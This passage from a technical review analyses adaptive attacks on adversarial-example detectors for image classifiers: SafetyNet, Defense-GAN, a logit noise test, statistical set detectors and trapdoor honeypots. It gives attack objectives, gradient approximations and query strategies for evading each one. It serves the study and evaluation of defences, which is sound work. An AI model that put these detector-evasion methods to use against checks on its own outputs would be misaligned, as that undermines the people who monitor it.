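BUZz held up well but considerably reduced accuracy. The Odds are Odd helped on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on Fashion-MNIST. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that rejection helps by leaving the attacker with less training data. In their attack, the substitute model has no adversarial class, so they discard every image that the defence rejects.

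This also means their attacker never models the detector. Someone following Carlini and Wagner's protocol would build a separate version of BUZz with guessed transformations and attack all of its classifiers at once. Mahmood and colleagues didn't try this, and leave open whether the rejected images would have improved the substitute. Given how much the extra class helped the attacker in the malware experiment, the low success rates against BUZz may not hold for an attacker who knows the method.

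The results also show how much the attack depends on similar data. The same attack fooled the undefended network 74 per cent of the time when the attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images, but only 21 per cent of the time when the attacker had 1 per cent of them.

### Transfer between different kinds of detector

In Carlini and Wagner's protocol, the attacker's copy has the same design as the real detector. Recent work on detectors of AI-generated and manipulated images drops this assumption. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* covers 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. It attacks each detector and tests the results on all the others, which gives 3,540 pairs per attack, enough to separate the effects of architecture and data.

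*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated images, varying their training data and detection method. The detectors remained highly vulnerable even when the attacker knew neither. Evading them is easier than evading an adversarial-example detector, because the attacker doesn't also have to keep a classifier's answer wrong.

Some attacks described as transfer attacks don't target the detector. *USAD* (2026), which presents a statistical test for sets of images, reports exceptional robustness to adversarial examples transferred from other networks. The attacker made the examples on one classifier, and the defender examined them using features from another. The attacker did not try to evade the test, so the result applies to a zero-knowledge attacker.

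*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* contains the closest recent match to Carlini and Wagner's test of Metzen's detector. The attacker has access to the classifier, and the detectors differ. Two of them use the Mahalanobis distance, one assuming that all classes have the same spread and the other fitting a separate spread to each class. An attack designed to lower only the first detector's score also cut the second's true positive rate to zero, although each detector had its own threshold, set at a 5 per cent false positive rate on held-out images. The changes were large, with an L2 distortion of about 12, so the experiment doesn't show that an attack limited to small changes would transfer as well.

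## SafetyNet and Defense-GAN

The attacks so far follow gradients, either those of the real detector or those of a copy. SafetyNet and Defense-GAN try to make the gradients useless, even to an attacker who has the weights. This approach is known as gradient obfuscation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains sudden steps or numerically unstable operations.
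- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence draws random numbers.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, which shrink or magnify the gradient until it is unusable.

Obfuscation makes adversarial examples harder to find by gradient descent but doesn't eliminate them. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscation. They broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly.

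### How SafetyNet judges an input

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, start from the hypothesis that adversarial examples produce unusual patterns of activity in a classifier's late layers. Their detector works in three steps:

1. It takes the outputs of the units in a late layer and cuts each one at fixed quantisation thresholds. With three thresholds, each output becomes one of four levels. The list of levels is the input's code, c.
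2. A support vector machine, a classifier that compares new cases with stored training cases, judges the code.
3. The detector also rejects the input if the classifier is unsure, meaning that the ratio of its second-highest to its highest probability exceeds a limit. The limit is 0.25 for CIFAR-10, so an image with probabilities of 60 per cent for dog and 15 per cent for cat only just passes.

The support vector machine computes

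f(c) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp( −‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ² ) + b

where the cᵢ are stored codes, yᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and αᵢ and b are numbers fixed in training. The sign of f(c) decides whether the input counts as adversarial.

This function gives an attacker almost no gradient. Suppose a quantisation threshold lies at 0.5 and a unit's output is 0.43. Raising the output to 0.44 leaves its level unchanged. Unless some other unit crosses a threshold, the code and the score stay the same, so the gradient is zero.

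Smoothing the steps does not fully solve the problem, because the exponential term is also very flat. A stored code at distance σ contributes 0.61 of its weight to the score, and one at distance 5σ contributes about 0.000004 of its weight. If σ is small, the score is practically equal to b almost everywhere. Taking a logarithm solved a similar problem in the attack on kernel density, but it doesn't work where the gradient is exactly zero.

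The ratio rule is much easier to satisfy. After softmax, the second-highest probability divided by the highest is exp(Z₂ − Z₁), where Z₁ and Z₂ are the highest and second-highest logits. To keep this ratio at or below 0.25, Z₁ must exceed Z₂ by at least ln 4, or about 1.39. The attacker can achieve this by raising the confidence margin κ. If the defender secretly lowered the limit to 0.05, a gap of 3.0 would be enough.

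Lu and colleagues expected this to put the attacker at a disadvantage. In their experiments, adversarial examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence tended to have more unusual codes, which made them easier for the support vector machine to detect. Examples mislabeled with low confidence were harder to detect this way, but the ratio rule rejected many of them.

### The designers' tests of SafetyNet

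On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues ran four attacks against the classifier and detector together. Depending on the attack, 3 to 10 per cent of the resulting images were both misclassified and accepted. For Metzen and colleagues' detector network with the same ratio rule, the range was 1 to 35 per cent. The ratio rule on its own rejected 7 per cent of clean images.

Some of these attacks seem to have been weak. In the L2 attack on SafetyNet, about 70 per cent of the images kept their correct label. Such attacks seldom fail against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, so the search probably stalled before it had even fooled the classifier, unless a tight limit on distortion stopped it.

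Lu and colleagues also tested SafetyNet on their own task, SceneProof, in which a classifier decides whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. They compared attacks that used SafetyNet's internals with attacks transferred from other networks. Without any attack, 9.7 per cent of the fake pairs passed as real. The attack that used the internals raised this to 16.3 per cent, but the best transferred attack raised it to 17.2 per cent. In the other direction, 3.7 per cent of real scenes passed as fake under the attack that used the internals, compared with 27.2 per cent under the best transferred attack.

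An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less. When the better-informed attacker does worse, Athalye and colleagues treat it as a sign that the gradients are misleading and that a better attack exists. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned such warnings into automatic checks. One flags an input whose gradient is zero, and another flags an attack that fails even with no limit on distortion.

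Lu and colleagues tried to get around the missing gradient. They replaced the quantisation steps with smooth curves, increased σ, and attacked the smoothed detector. They attributed the attack's poor results to the difficulty of making the detector smooth enough to search while keeping it close to the real one.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique from Athalye and colleagues, avoids most of this trade-off. The attacker runs the real defence to compute its output and uses a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient. Each step is slightly wrong, but the attacker always knows what the real system does with the current image. Using the approximation for both the output and the gradient, as Lu and colleagues did, was completely ineffective against one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke and many times less effective against another. Athalye and colleagues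 did not test SafetyNet.

Lu and colleagues also argued that SafetyNet is hard to attack in principle, but their conclusion does not follow. They noted that an attacker could take the code of an accepted image and look for an adversarial example with the same code. The inputs that give one unit a prescribed level can form several separate regions, so the search is not convex, and they concluded that it is intractable. But finding ordinary adversarial examples is not a convex problem either, and gradient descent solves it routinely. The attacker also doesn't need one particular code, since any code that the support vector machine accepts will do.

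### Defense-GAN's reconstruction error

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image that resembles the training data. For each input x, the defence searches for the list z* whose image G(z*) is closest to x, and passes G(z*) to the classifier instead of x. The generator should be able to reproduce a natural image but not the adversarial change. The search runs gradient descent from several random starting points, for example 200 steps from each of ten.

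The detector's score is the difference that remains:

s(x) = ‖G(z*) − x‖²

The defence rejects x if this reconstruction error exceeds τ. Samangouei and colleagues did not recommend a value for τ. They published ROC curves for only one attack, the fast gradient sign method, which they ran on a substitute model without trying to evade the detector. Even this attack was hard to detect at low false positive rates when its changes to the input were small.

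To get the gradient of the whole defence, an attacker has to differentiate through all 200 steps of the search, which Samangouei and colleagues considered prohibitively difficult. When they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with full knowledge of the defence, the accuracy of one MNIST classifier fell only from 99.7 to 98.9 per cent. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the long computation had broken the gradients, because an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed.

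Athalye and colleagues avoided Defense-GAN's search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own images. The attacker adjusts the generator's input z until G(z) is close to the original image but misclassified, which requires differentiating through the generator only once. This attack always succeeded when they assumed that Defense-GAN finds the closest generator image exactly. In practice, the search ends at a slightly different image, and the attack fails. They then used their approximate-gradient technique on the real defence and reduced its accuracy to 55 per cent.

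Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, made the generator-based attack work despite small errors in the search by requiring the classifier to be wrong on average over many randomly shifted copies of G(z). In a later version of the paper, this attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3 per cent under the same distortion limit, an L2 distance of about 4.0, and to 5 per cent with the designers' own search settings.

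These attackers knew everything except the random starting points, and they were targeting the classifier. Their images would probably also pass the detector because, as with the median density, any τ that accepts natural images should accept the attack images too. An image from the generator has a reconstruction error of nearly zero, while a natural image usually differs a little from anything the generator can produce.

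### Stochastic substitute training

An attacker without the weights can replace the obfuscated system with a smooth imitation. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, did this as follows:

1. Make several copies of the images to attack and add random noise to them, with a different noise level for each copy.
2. Submit the noisy images to the defended system. Record the logits and, if there is a separate detector, its scores.
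3. Train an ordinary neural network to reproduce the recorded logits, and another to reproduce the detector's scores.
4. Attack these substitutes with Carlini and Wagner's loss.
5. After each step, submit the current image to the real system. Keep the least distorted image that succeeds, and raise κ before starting a new run.

For the substitute classifier, the training loss is the mean squared error

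(1/N) Σₙ (1/K) Σⱼ ( Zⱼ(xₙ + rₙ) − Z′ⱼ(xₙ + rₙ) )²

where Z and Z′ are the logits of the real system and the substitute, rₙ is the noise added to image xₙ, N is the number of noisy images and K is the number of classes. Hashemi and colleagues used logits because small amounts of noise may change the probabilities too little to measure.

The noise gives the substitute a slope where the real system is flat. Suppose again that a unit changes level at 0.5, and that noise shifts its output by a uniformly random amount between -0.2 and 0.2. If the output without noise is 0.40, a quarter of the noisy copies cross the threshold, compared with 37.5 per cent if it is 0.45. The real code is the same at 0.40 and 0.45, but the average over the noisy copies differs, and a smooth network trained with squared error learns roughly that average.

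Hashemi and colleagues measured the benefit of noisy copies on an undefended MNIST classifier. The attack needed a mean L2 distortion of 1.57 when they trained the substitute on noisy copies and 3.10 when they trained it on clean ones. An attacker with the real weights needed 1.25.

### Results against SafetyNet

To attack SafetyNet, Hashemi and colleagues trained two substitute classifiers and one substitute detector. The substitute detector took raw pixels as input because they assumed that the attacker did not know which layer SafetyNet uses. The attack did not use the quantisation thresholds either. A candidate counted as a success if the classifier misclassified it, the confidence ratio was below 0.25 and the support vector machine accepted it.

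The attack succeeded on 98 of the first 100 MNIST images that the system classified correctly and accepted, with a mean L2 distortion of 3.37. SafetyNet roughly doubled the distortion needed, from 1.57 without a defence, but the result was still below the 3.81 that Carlini and Wagner thought noticeable.

However, Hashemi and colleagues attacked their own version of SafetyNet, because Lu and colleagues had not published their code. They put it on a small MNIST classifier, whereas the original experiments used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SceneProof. They also had to choose the quantisation thresholds, and used the quartiles of the layer's positive outputs. They say the attack works with any thresholds, which is plausible because it never uses them, but they report results for only one choice. A version with a smaller σ or fewer levels might be harder to imitate.

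The attackers also saw all ten logits and the detector's probability for every query. Sorting past queries by score would soon let them narrow down a hidden τ, since it must lie between the highest score that the system accepted and the lowest that it rejected. The experiment shows that SafetyNet's discrete codes do not protect it once its scores are visible, but it is therefore a poor test of a secret threshold.

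### Results against Defense-GAN

The same method was less effective against Defense-GAN. Hashemi and colleagues trained four substitutes on its logits. Because each query was slow, they attacked only 15 images, and succeeded on 12 (80 per cent) with a mean L2 distortion of 4.00. They think the generator removed much of the noise before the image reached the classifier, so different noisy copies produced nearly the same logits and gave little information for training the substitutes.

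They then tried a simpler attack. They trained one substitute on noisy MNIST images with the ordinary labels, without querying Defense-GAN. While attacking this substitute, they checked each candidate on a fast version of the defence with 30 search steps and one starting point. If the candidate fooled this version, they tried it on the full version and counted a success only if it fooled that version three times in a row. The attack succeeded on all 100 images, with a mean distortion of 3.23.

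The largest reconstruction error among these images was 0.0431, below the threshold of 0.0536, so the detector would have accepted all of them. The choice of threshold probably explains much of this result, although it looks like a serious failure of the detector because the attack's objective did not include the reconstruction error.

Samangouei and colleagues had not given a value for τ, so Hashemi and colleagues set it to the largest error among 9,713 clean images that the system classified correctly. About one in 10,000 new images of that kind would exceed such a threshold. Both teams' figures appear to be averages over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If so, τ allows an L2 distance of up to √(784 × 0.0536), or about 6.5, between the input and the generator's closest image.

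That is twice the attack's mean distortion. Suppose the generator can reproduce an original image perfectly. If an attacker changes that image by an L2 distance of 3.23, the result is at most 3.23 away from a generator image, so if the search works well, its error is at most 3.23²/784, or 0.013. Hashemi and colleagues measured an average error of 0.0157. A detector with this threshold can catch only very large changes. A defender willing to reject 1 or 5 per cent of clean images could set τ much lower, but Hashemi and colleagues did not report how many of their images would still have passed.

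They also describe this attacker as knowing nothing about the defence, the detector or the classifier's parameters, which is true of the substitute's training but not of the whole attack. It is fairer to say that the attack needed no gradients or training queries but did need many tests on the real system. The attacker tested every candidate on the defended model and kept the ones that worked. The attacker also chose target classes from the original classifier's scores, trying the second, third and fourth most probable. Running the fast version requires control over the defence's settings, which an outsider would not normally have.

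### If the attacker sees only accept or reject

Stochastic substitute training depends on logits and scores, which it fits by squared error. A system that reveals only whether it accepts an input, or the label of an accepted input, does not provide these values. For comparison, Hashemi and colleagues ran two attacks that did not use logits. One trained a substitute on labels obtained by querying the defence. The other sent no queries and transferred images from four pretrained classifiers. The ranges in the table come from different distortion settings.

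| Attack | Feedback used to make the images | Success against SafetyNet | Success against Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic substitute training | Logits, detector scores and decisions | 98% | 80% |
| Substitute trained on labels | Labels | 0% | 0–7% |
| Transfer from four classifiers | None | 0–17% | 1–18% |

Hiding the scores therefore seems to help the defender considerably, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because neither of the two weaker attacks tried to evade the detector. In one test against Defense-GAN, 92 of 100 images fooled the classifier, but the detector rejected every one. Pintor and colleagues class this as a failure of the attack, because the attacker optimised against a model that left out part of the defence.

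An attacker could still learn something about the detector from yes-or-no answers. The attacker could submit many noisy copies of an image and use the share that the system rejects as a rough score. With 100 copies and a true rejection rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points. This method takes far more queries than reading the score directly, and it gives no information where the system accepts or rejects every copy. Other attacks search along the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs without training a substitute.

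An attacker who knows SafetyNet's method may do better to train a complete copy on similar data, as Carlini and Wagner did in their tests of detector networks. The attacker could then use approximate gradients on the copy. Lu and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer to SafetyNet from ordinary networks and from networks with Metzen's detector, but not from a second SafetyNet.

The simpler attack on Defense-GAN would work almost as well if the attacker saw only the system's decision and label, because it used the real system only to check whether each candidate worked. Without the original classifier's scores, the attacker could try all nine wrong classes. If the system showed the decision but not the label, the attacker would have to rely on the substitute to judge whether the label was wrong. With no feedback, the attacker could not select the candidates that worked, and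 would have to use a larger margin and accept that some images would fail.

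## A statistical test on the logits

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) builds a detector using noisy copies of images, which Hashemi and colleagues used to attack one. Roth and colleagues argue that an attack fits its changes so closely to one image that random noise partly undoes their effect. Adding noise to an adversarial example therefore tends to move its logits back towards the true class, while adding noise to a natural image moves its logits in no particular direction.

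### How the test works

Suppose the network labels x as class t, and let i be any other class. The gap between their logits is

Δᵢ(x) = Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₜ

which is negative because t has the largest logit. The test adds random noise η to the image many times and measures how much the gap changes on average:

sᵢ(x) = ( E[Δᵢ(x + η)] − Δᵢ(x) − μₜᵢ ) / σₜᵢ

Here E is the average over the noise, and μₜᵢ and σₜᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the same change for natural images of class t. The test needs separate values for each pair of classes because a network confuses some pairs more easily than others. It rejects x if sᵢ(x) ≥ τₜᵢ for any class i.

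Suppose an image has a logit of 12 for cat and 4 for dog, so the gap (dog minus cat) is −8. If noise changes the average gap to −7, the shift is 1. If natural cat images have a mean shift of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the score is 0. If the image is instead an altered image of a dog, noise might change the gap to −2. The shift is then 6 and the score is 3.3.

Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, each with its own threshold. Roth and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most adversarial examples in a held-out set while keeping the false positive rate below 1 per cent, or below 5 per cent in their tests of harder attacks. They drew 256 copies for each of several types and strengths of noise, and took a majority vote.

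Averaging over 256 noisy copies divides the random variation in the score by 16. An attacker who knows the type of noise can therefore compute nearly the same score from other draws, even though they can't predict the detector's draws.

### The designers' results

On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1 per cent of adversarial examples made on a wide residual network, with a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and clips each pixel back to within the distortion limit, here an L∞ limit of 8/255. The attacker was zero-knowledge, since PGD targeted only the classifier.

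Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and its noise. At each step, this attacker averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The test still caught 71.4 per cent of the images at a false positive rate of 4.5 per cent. Although it missed more than a quarter of the images, they concluded that even an attacker who knows the defence cannot evade it.

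### Why ordinary attacks fail the test

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* explains these results by splitting the shift into two parts:

E[Z(x + η)ᵢ − Z(x + η)ₜ] + [Z(x)ₜ − Z(x)ᵢ]

The first part is large when noise easily changes the label to i. The second is large when the network is very confident in t without noise. In a natural image, the two nearly cancel.

PGD keeps raising the network's confidence, which makes the second part abnormally large. When Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest distortion, it stops close to the boundary between classes. The second part is then small, but the first is large because a little noise pushes the image back across the boundary. Averaging PGD over noisy copies reduces the first part but not the second.

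Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) use the same effect to detect attacks on medical scans in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. Their detector adds noise to a scan and rejects it if the predicted probability of disease changes by more than two standard deviations of the change for clean scans. On average, it caught 94.8 per cent of attacks with a false positive rate of 3.0 per cent. But the iterative attacks they tested stopped as soon as the label changed, which leaves an image near the decision boundary, where noise has the most effect.

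They conclude that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against this detector, but they did not test any. An attacker might evade it by continuing the attack past the decision boundary until the network is very confident. The detector compares probabilities, which hardly change at high confidence. If noise lowers the logit from 10 to 6, for example, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975.

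### Logit mimicry

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, evade the logit test by giving the altered image ordinary logits. The attacker takes natural images that the network labels as the target class t and computes two averages: hₜ, their mean logits, and h′ₜ, their mean logits with noise. The attack then minimises

α ‖Z(x′) − hₜ‖ + (1 − α) ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′ₜ‖

with α = 0.25, using 50 steps of PGD and an L∞ limit of 8/255.

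If the attack reproduces both averages exactly, the gap between any class i and t shifts by μₜᵢ, the average shift for natural images of class t. Every score sᵢ(x′) is then zero, which is about the median for natural images of that class if their scores are roughly symmetric. As with the median density, the image therefore passes at any usable thresholds, so the attacker doesn't need to know them.

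The attack also has room for error because the test compares each image with nine other classes, and each comparison needs a higher threshold to keep the total false positive rate low. If the nine scores were independent and normally distributed, a total rate of 5 per cent would put each threshold about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.64 for a single score. The real scores are correlated, so the thresholds are somewhat closer to the mean.

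Hosseini and colleagues also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes an image's clean logits and average noisy logits as input. It can learn to detect abnormal confidence as well as movement towards another class. They trained it on Carlini and Wagner's attack and tested both detectors on CIFAR-10 with four strengths of noise. The table gives the range of true positive rates at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

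| Detector | Ordinary attack | Attack averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 55.4–99.9% | 48.8–88.2% | 0–2.2% |
| Trained network | 99.0–100% | 81.6–99.6% | 0–1.6% |

All three attacks fooled the classifier more than 99 per cent of the time. Both detectors rejected mimicry images less often than natural ones.

The results for the strongest noise support the idea that the test often reacts to confidence. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, so after clipping about 92 per cent of the values were at −1 or 1. Almost nothing of the original image was left, so the noisy logits can hardly have depended on it. The test still caught 98.6 per cent of ordinary attacks, so it must have been reacting mainly to the clean logits.

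The mimicry attack uses the classifier, the type of noise and a sample of natural images. It doesn't use the thresholds, the values of μₜᵢ and σₜᵢ, or the trained network's weights, so the attacker has limited knowledge, although Hosseini and colleagues call it white-box. The attacker's images and the detector's training images both came from the CIFAR-10 validation set, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack works with less similar data.

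### Retraining the detector

Hosseini and colleagues next trained the small network on mimicry images. It caught 62.7 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, so their logits differed from those of natural images. The mimicry images may have been too typical, because the attack aims every image of a class at the same average, while natural images vary around it.

An attacker given the new detector's weights got past it by adding a second loss, −log p, where p is the detector's probability that the image is natural. This perfect-knowledge attack cut the detector's true positive rate to 1.7 per cent.

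They then tried to repair the detector over 25 rounds. In each round, they attacked the current version and trained it further on 1,000 of the resulting images and 1,000 natural ones. The final detector caught 83.1 per cent of the original mimicry images, but only 2.9 per cent of images from a new attack that used its weights. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but they tested only one small type of detector on one ordinary classifier.

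The attacker without the detector's weights made no allowance for the retraining, so the difference between 83.1 and 2.9 per cent may not mean that hiding the weights works. An attacker who knew about the retraining could run the same 25 rounds on similar data and attack the resulting copy, as Carlini and Wagner did when they tested detector networks. Hosseini and colleagues did not try this attack.

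### Copying a single natural image

The attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* is even simpler because it doesn't compute class averages. It picks one natural image xₜ from another class and minimises ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖². The experiments used Roth and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10, with the 8/255 perturbation limit at which they had reported a true positive rate of 71.4 per cent.

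Matching only the clean logits cut that rate to 17 per cent when the test used one source of noise, and to 10 per cent when it used ten. When the attack also averaged the matching loss over noisy copies, the test detected none of the images, and every image fooled the classifier. Roth and colleagues' adaptive attack had also averaged over noise, so its weakness was its objective. The evaluation assumed perfect knowledge, but the logit-matching objective doesn't contain the thresholds either.

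It is unclear how well the test would work on an adversarially trained classifier. Researchers had already found it hard to make an image match the logits of another class on such networks, so logit matching would probably be less effective.

### Matching every layer

Some detectors examine a whole set of images at once. Each image may look natural on its own while the set does not, for example because the logits vary too little from image to image. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on such detectors, the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA), which was developed at Amazon Web Services.

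SIA measures the difference between two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a given layer, let k be a similarity that is 1 when two images produce the same output and falls towards 0 as their outputs move apart. Then

MMD = (average k within the natural set) + (average k within the attack set) − 2 · (average k between the sets)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is close to zero. SIA alters a batch of 250 images together to minimise

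γ · (sum of the MMD over all layers) + (sum of the classifier's losses on the target classes)

The constant γ sets how much the attack favours looking natural over fooling the classifier.

An attack that matches only one layer can still be detected at another. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the fifth layer of a CIFAR-10 network, a detector at that layer caught 3 per cent of sets of 100 images, but a detector at the fourteenth layer caught every set. Matching every layer reduced the detection rate to between 0 and 3 per cent throughout the network, and 97 per cent of the images still fooled the classifier. Quadrupling γ reduced that share to 58 per cent.

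SIA also worked against SAMMD, a detector that applies an MMD test to features from late in the network. SAMMD caught every set of 50 images from standard attacks, but only 6 per cent of sets of 300 SIA images. With 2,000 attack images, half of them used for tuning, it detected SIA 78 per cent of the time.

Kaya and colleagues then tested SIA unchanged on four detectors that judge single images. The table shows each detector's false positive rate when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of attacks. Random guessing would give a rate of 95 per cent.

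| Detector | What it examines | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Late-layer features | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | Late-layer features | 34% | 92% |
| The Odds are Odd | Logits under noise | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | Nearest neighbours at several layers | 83% | 90% |

They count all four, along with SAMMD, as defeated. This is fair in that nobody could use a detector with such high false positive rates. But JTLA was already nearly useless against PGD, and the logit test could still partly separate the images. Its score on a measure limited to false positive rates below 20 per cent, where 0.5 is chance, fell only from 0.71 to 0.65. SIA doesn't match logits under noise, which may explain why it damaged this test less than logit mimicry did.

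The SIA attacker has the classifier but doesn't need the detector's threshold or the details of its method, so they know less than a limited-knowledge attacker. The choice of γ is a partial exception, because Kaya and colleagues chose it for a single-layer version of the attack by checking how often SAMMD detected the resulting examples. An outsider would need a copy of SAMMD to do this.

SIA was weaker against a classifier with adversarial training. At an L∞ limit of 0.03, it fooled this classifier 42 per cent of the time, and SAMMD caught 37 per cent of sets of 300. Raising the limit to 0.07 increased these figures to 82 and 46 per cent.

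The test in *USAD* combines the spread of a set's features with their response to noise. *USAD* evaluates it against an attacker who has perfect knowledge and directly lowers the detector's score. For sets of ten images, the attack cut the detection rate of the spread measure alone from 100 to 18.6 per cent, but the combined test still caught 81.8 per cent. The attack's L∞ limit was 4/255, half the usual value, so the combined test may do worse against larger changes.

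### When the attacker lacks the classifier

These adaptive attacks all used the classifier's gradients. Mahmood and colleagues instead used substitute models and did not try to match natural logits. The logit test stopped more of their adversarial images than an undefended network did, by 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data.

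SIA loses much of its advantage when the attacker has no access to the classifier. When Kaya and colleagues made the images on one CIFAR-10 network and submitted them to another of the same design, 46 per cent fooled the second network. A detector at the most sensitive layer caught 84 per cent of sets of 100 images, compared with 3 per cent when the attacker had access to the classifier. It caught 19 per cent of sets of 50, so an attacker who submits few images could still avoid detection.

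## Honeypot detectors with a secret signature

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) plant a weakness, which they call a trapdoor, in the classifier and watch for attacks that exploit it, whereas the logit test relies on traces that attacks happen to leave. They describe the defence as a honeypot, the security term for a decoy that attracts intruders. The defender keeps secret a record of how the network responds to the trapdoor.

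### How the trapdoor works

A trapdoor is a faint pattern that makes the classifier answer with a chosen class t, whatever else is in the image. To protect every class of CIFAR-10, Shan and colleagues give each class its own pattern of five small squares, each 3 × 3 pixels, placed at random and filled with random colours. Inside the squares, the altered image is

T(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where δ holds the random colours and m is 0.1, so no pixel value moves by more than a tenth of its range. Outside the squares, the image stays the same.

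The defender then builds the detector:

1. Add the pattern for class t to randomly chosen training images from other classes, and label these copies t.
2. Train the classifier on the clean and altered images together. This is how an attacker would plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.
3. Let h(x) be the network's activations just before the softmax. Average h(T(x)) over many images to get the signature S for class t.
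4. When the classifier labels a new input t, compute the cosine similarity between h(x) and S, and reject the input if it exceeds τ.

The score is therefore

s(x) = h(x) · S / ( ‖h(x)‖ ‖S‖ )

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each class has its own τ.

Attacks tend to use the trapdoor because they search for a small change that produces the target class, and the trapdoor provides an easy one. The resulting image has activations similar to S. Trapdoors reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88.3 to 87.4 per cent with all ten classes protected.

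Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the classifier and its weights, but not the training data or the detector. They say the defender can replace both the trapdoor and the detector if the detector leaks.

### The guarantee and the designers' tests

Shan and colleagues support the design with two theorems, both of which assume that the pattern changes the label to t with probability at least 1 − μ. The first theorem states that an attack also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ if its activations are close enough to those of trapdoored images. The second covers the case where the attacker's images come from a different distribution. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the two distributions, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ − ρ.

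Both theorems show that attacks resembling the trapdoor succeed. To guarantee detection, Shan and colleagues would need to prove the converse, that successful attacks resemble the trapdoor. They acknowledge that they have not proved this, and rely on experiments to show that attackers follow the trapdoors.

The tests used six standard attacks on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces. The attackers did not know about the defence. With every class protected, the detector caught at least 94 per cent of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and at least 88 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent.

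Two of the usual ways around a hidden detector, raising the confidence margin κ and using a substitute model, also failed. Raising κ had helped adversarial images transfer past detector networks, but here the detector caught 97 to 100 per cent of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack at margins between 0 and 100, and every image at margins above 80. Shan and colleagues think a more demanding attack is more likely to follow the strong shortcut. When the substitute was the original classifier, before it had trapdoors, at most 3 per cent of the adversarial images fooled the trapdoored one. When the attacker trained a substitute on the trapdoored classifier's outputs, the substitute learned the trapdoors too, and the detector caught over 95 per cent of the resulting images.

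Adaptive attacks had more effect. Taking very small steps cut the detection rate on traffic signs to 81 per cent, but raising the trapdoored share of the training data from 10 to 30 per cent brought it back to 92 per cent. In the strongest test, the attacker knew the trapdoor and added a penalty for similarity to the signature. The detector still caught 76.6 per cent of the images at a 5 per cent false positive rate, and the L2 distortion was 6.3 times as large. The researchers concluded that even such an attacker has limited success.

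### Fooling whichever part is not yet fooled

Shan and colleagues shared their code with Nicholas Carlini before publication. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020), he attacked the original version of the defence within an L∞ limit of 8/255. His first attack used the same kind of penalty as theirs:

maximise L(x′) − λ · s(x′)

Here L is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the true class, so raising it pushes the image towards a wrong label. After 100 steps, this attack reduced the detector's AUC to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Carlini could not explain why the designers' version had failed. They may have chosen the weight λ poorly, since he found 5 too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8.

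A fixed weight causes trouble because the attack can spend its whole distortion allowance on one goal. If λ is too large, for example, the image may look harmless to the detector but keep its correct label. Carlini's second attack has no weight. It checks the label before each step:

- If the classifier is already wrong, the attack takes a step that lowers the detector's score.
- If the classifier is still right, the attack takes a step that raises the classifier's loss.

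The two kinds of step often point in opposite directions, so each can undo the last. To prevent this, Carlini removes from the classifier step any part that would change the detector's score. Let g_c be the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_d the gradient of the detector's score. The classifier step becomes

g_c − ( g_c · g_d / ‖g_d‖² ) g_d

The squared length of g_d in the denominator makes the result orthogonal to g_d, meaning at right angles to it. (Carlini's note prints ‖g_d‖ ‖g_c‖ there, which works only if the two gradients have the same length.)

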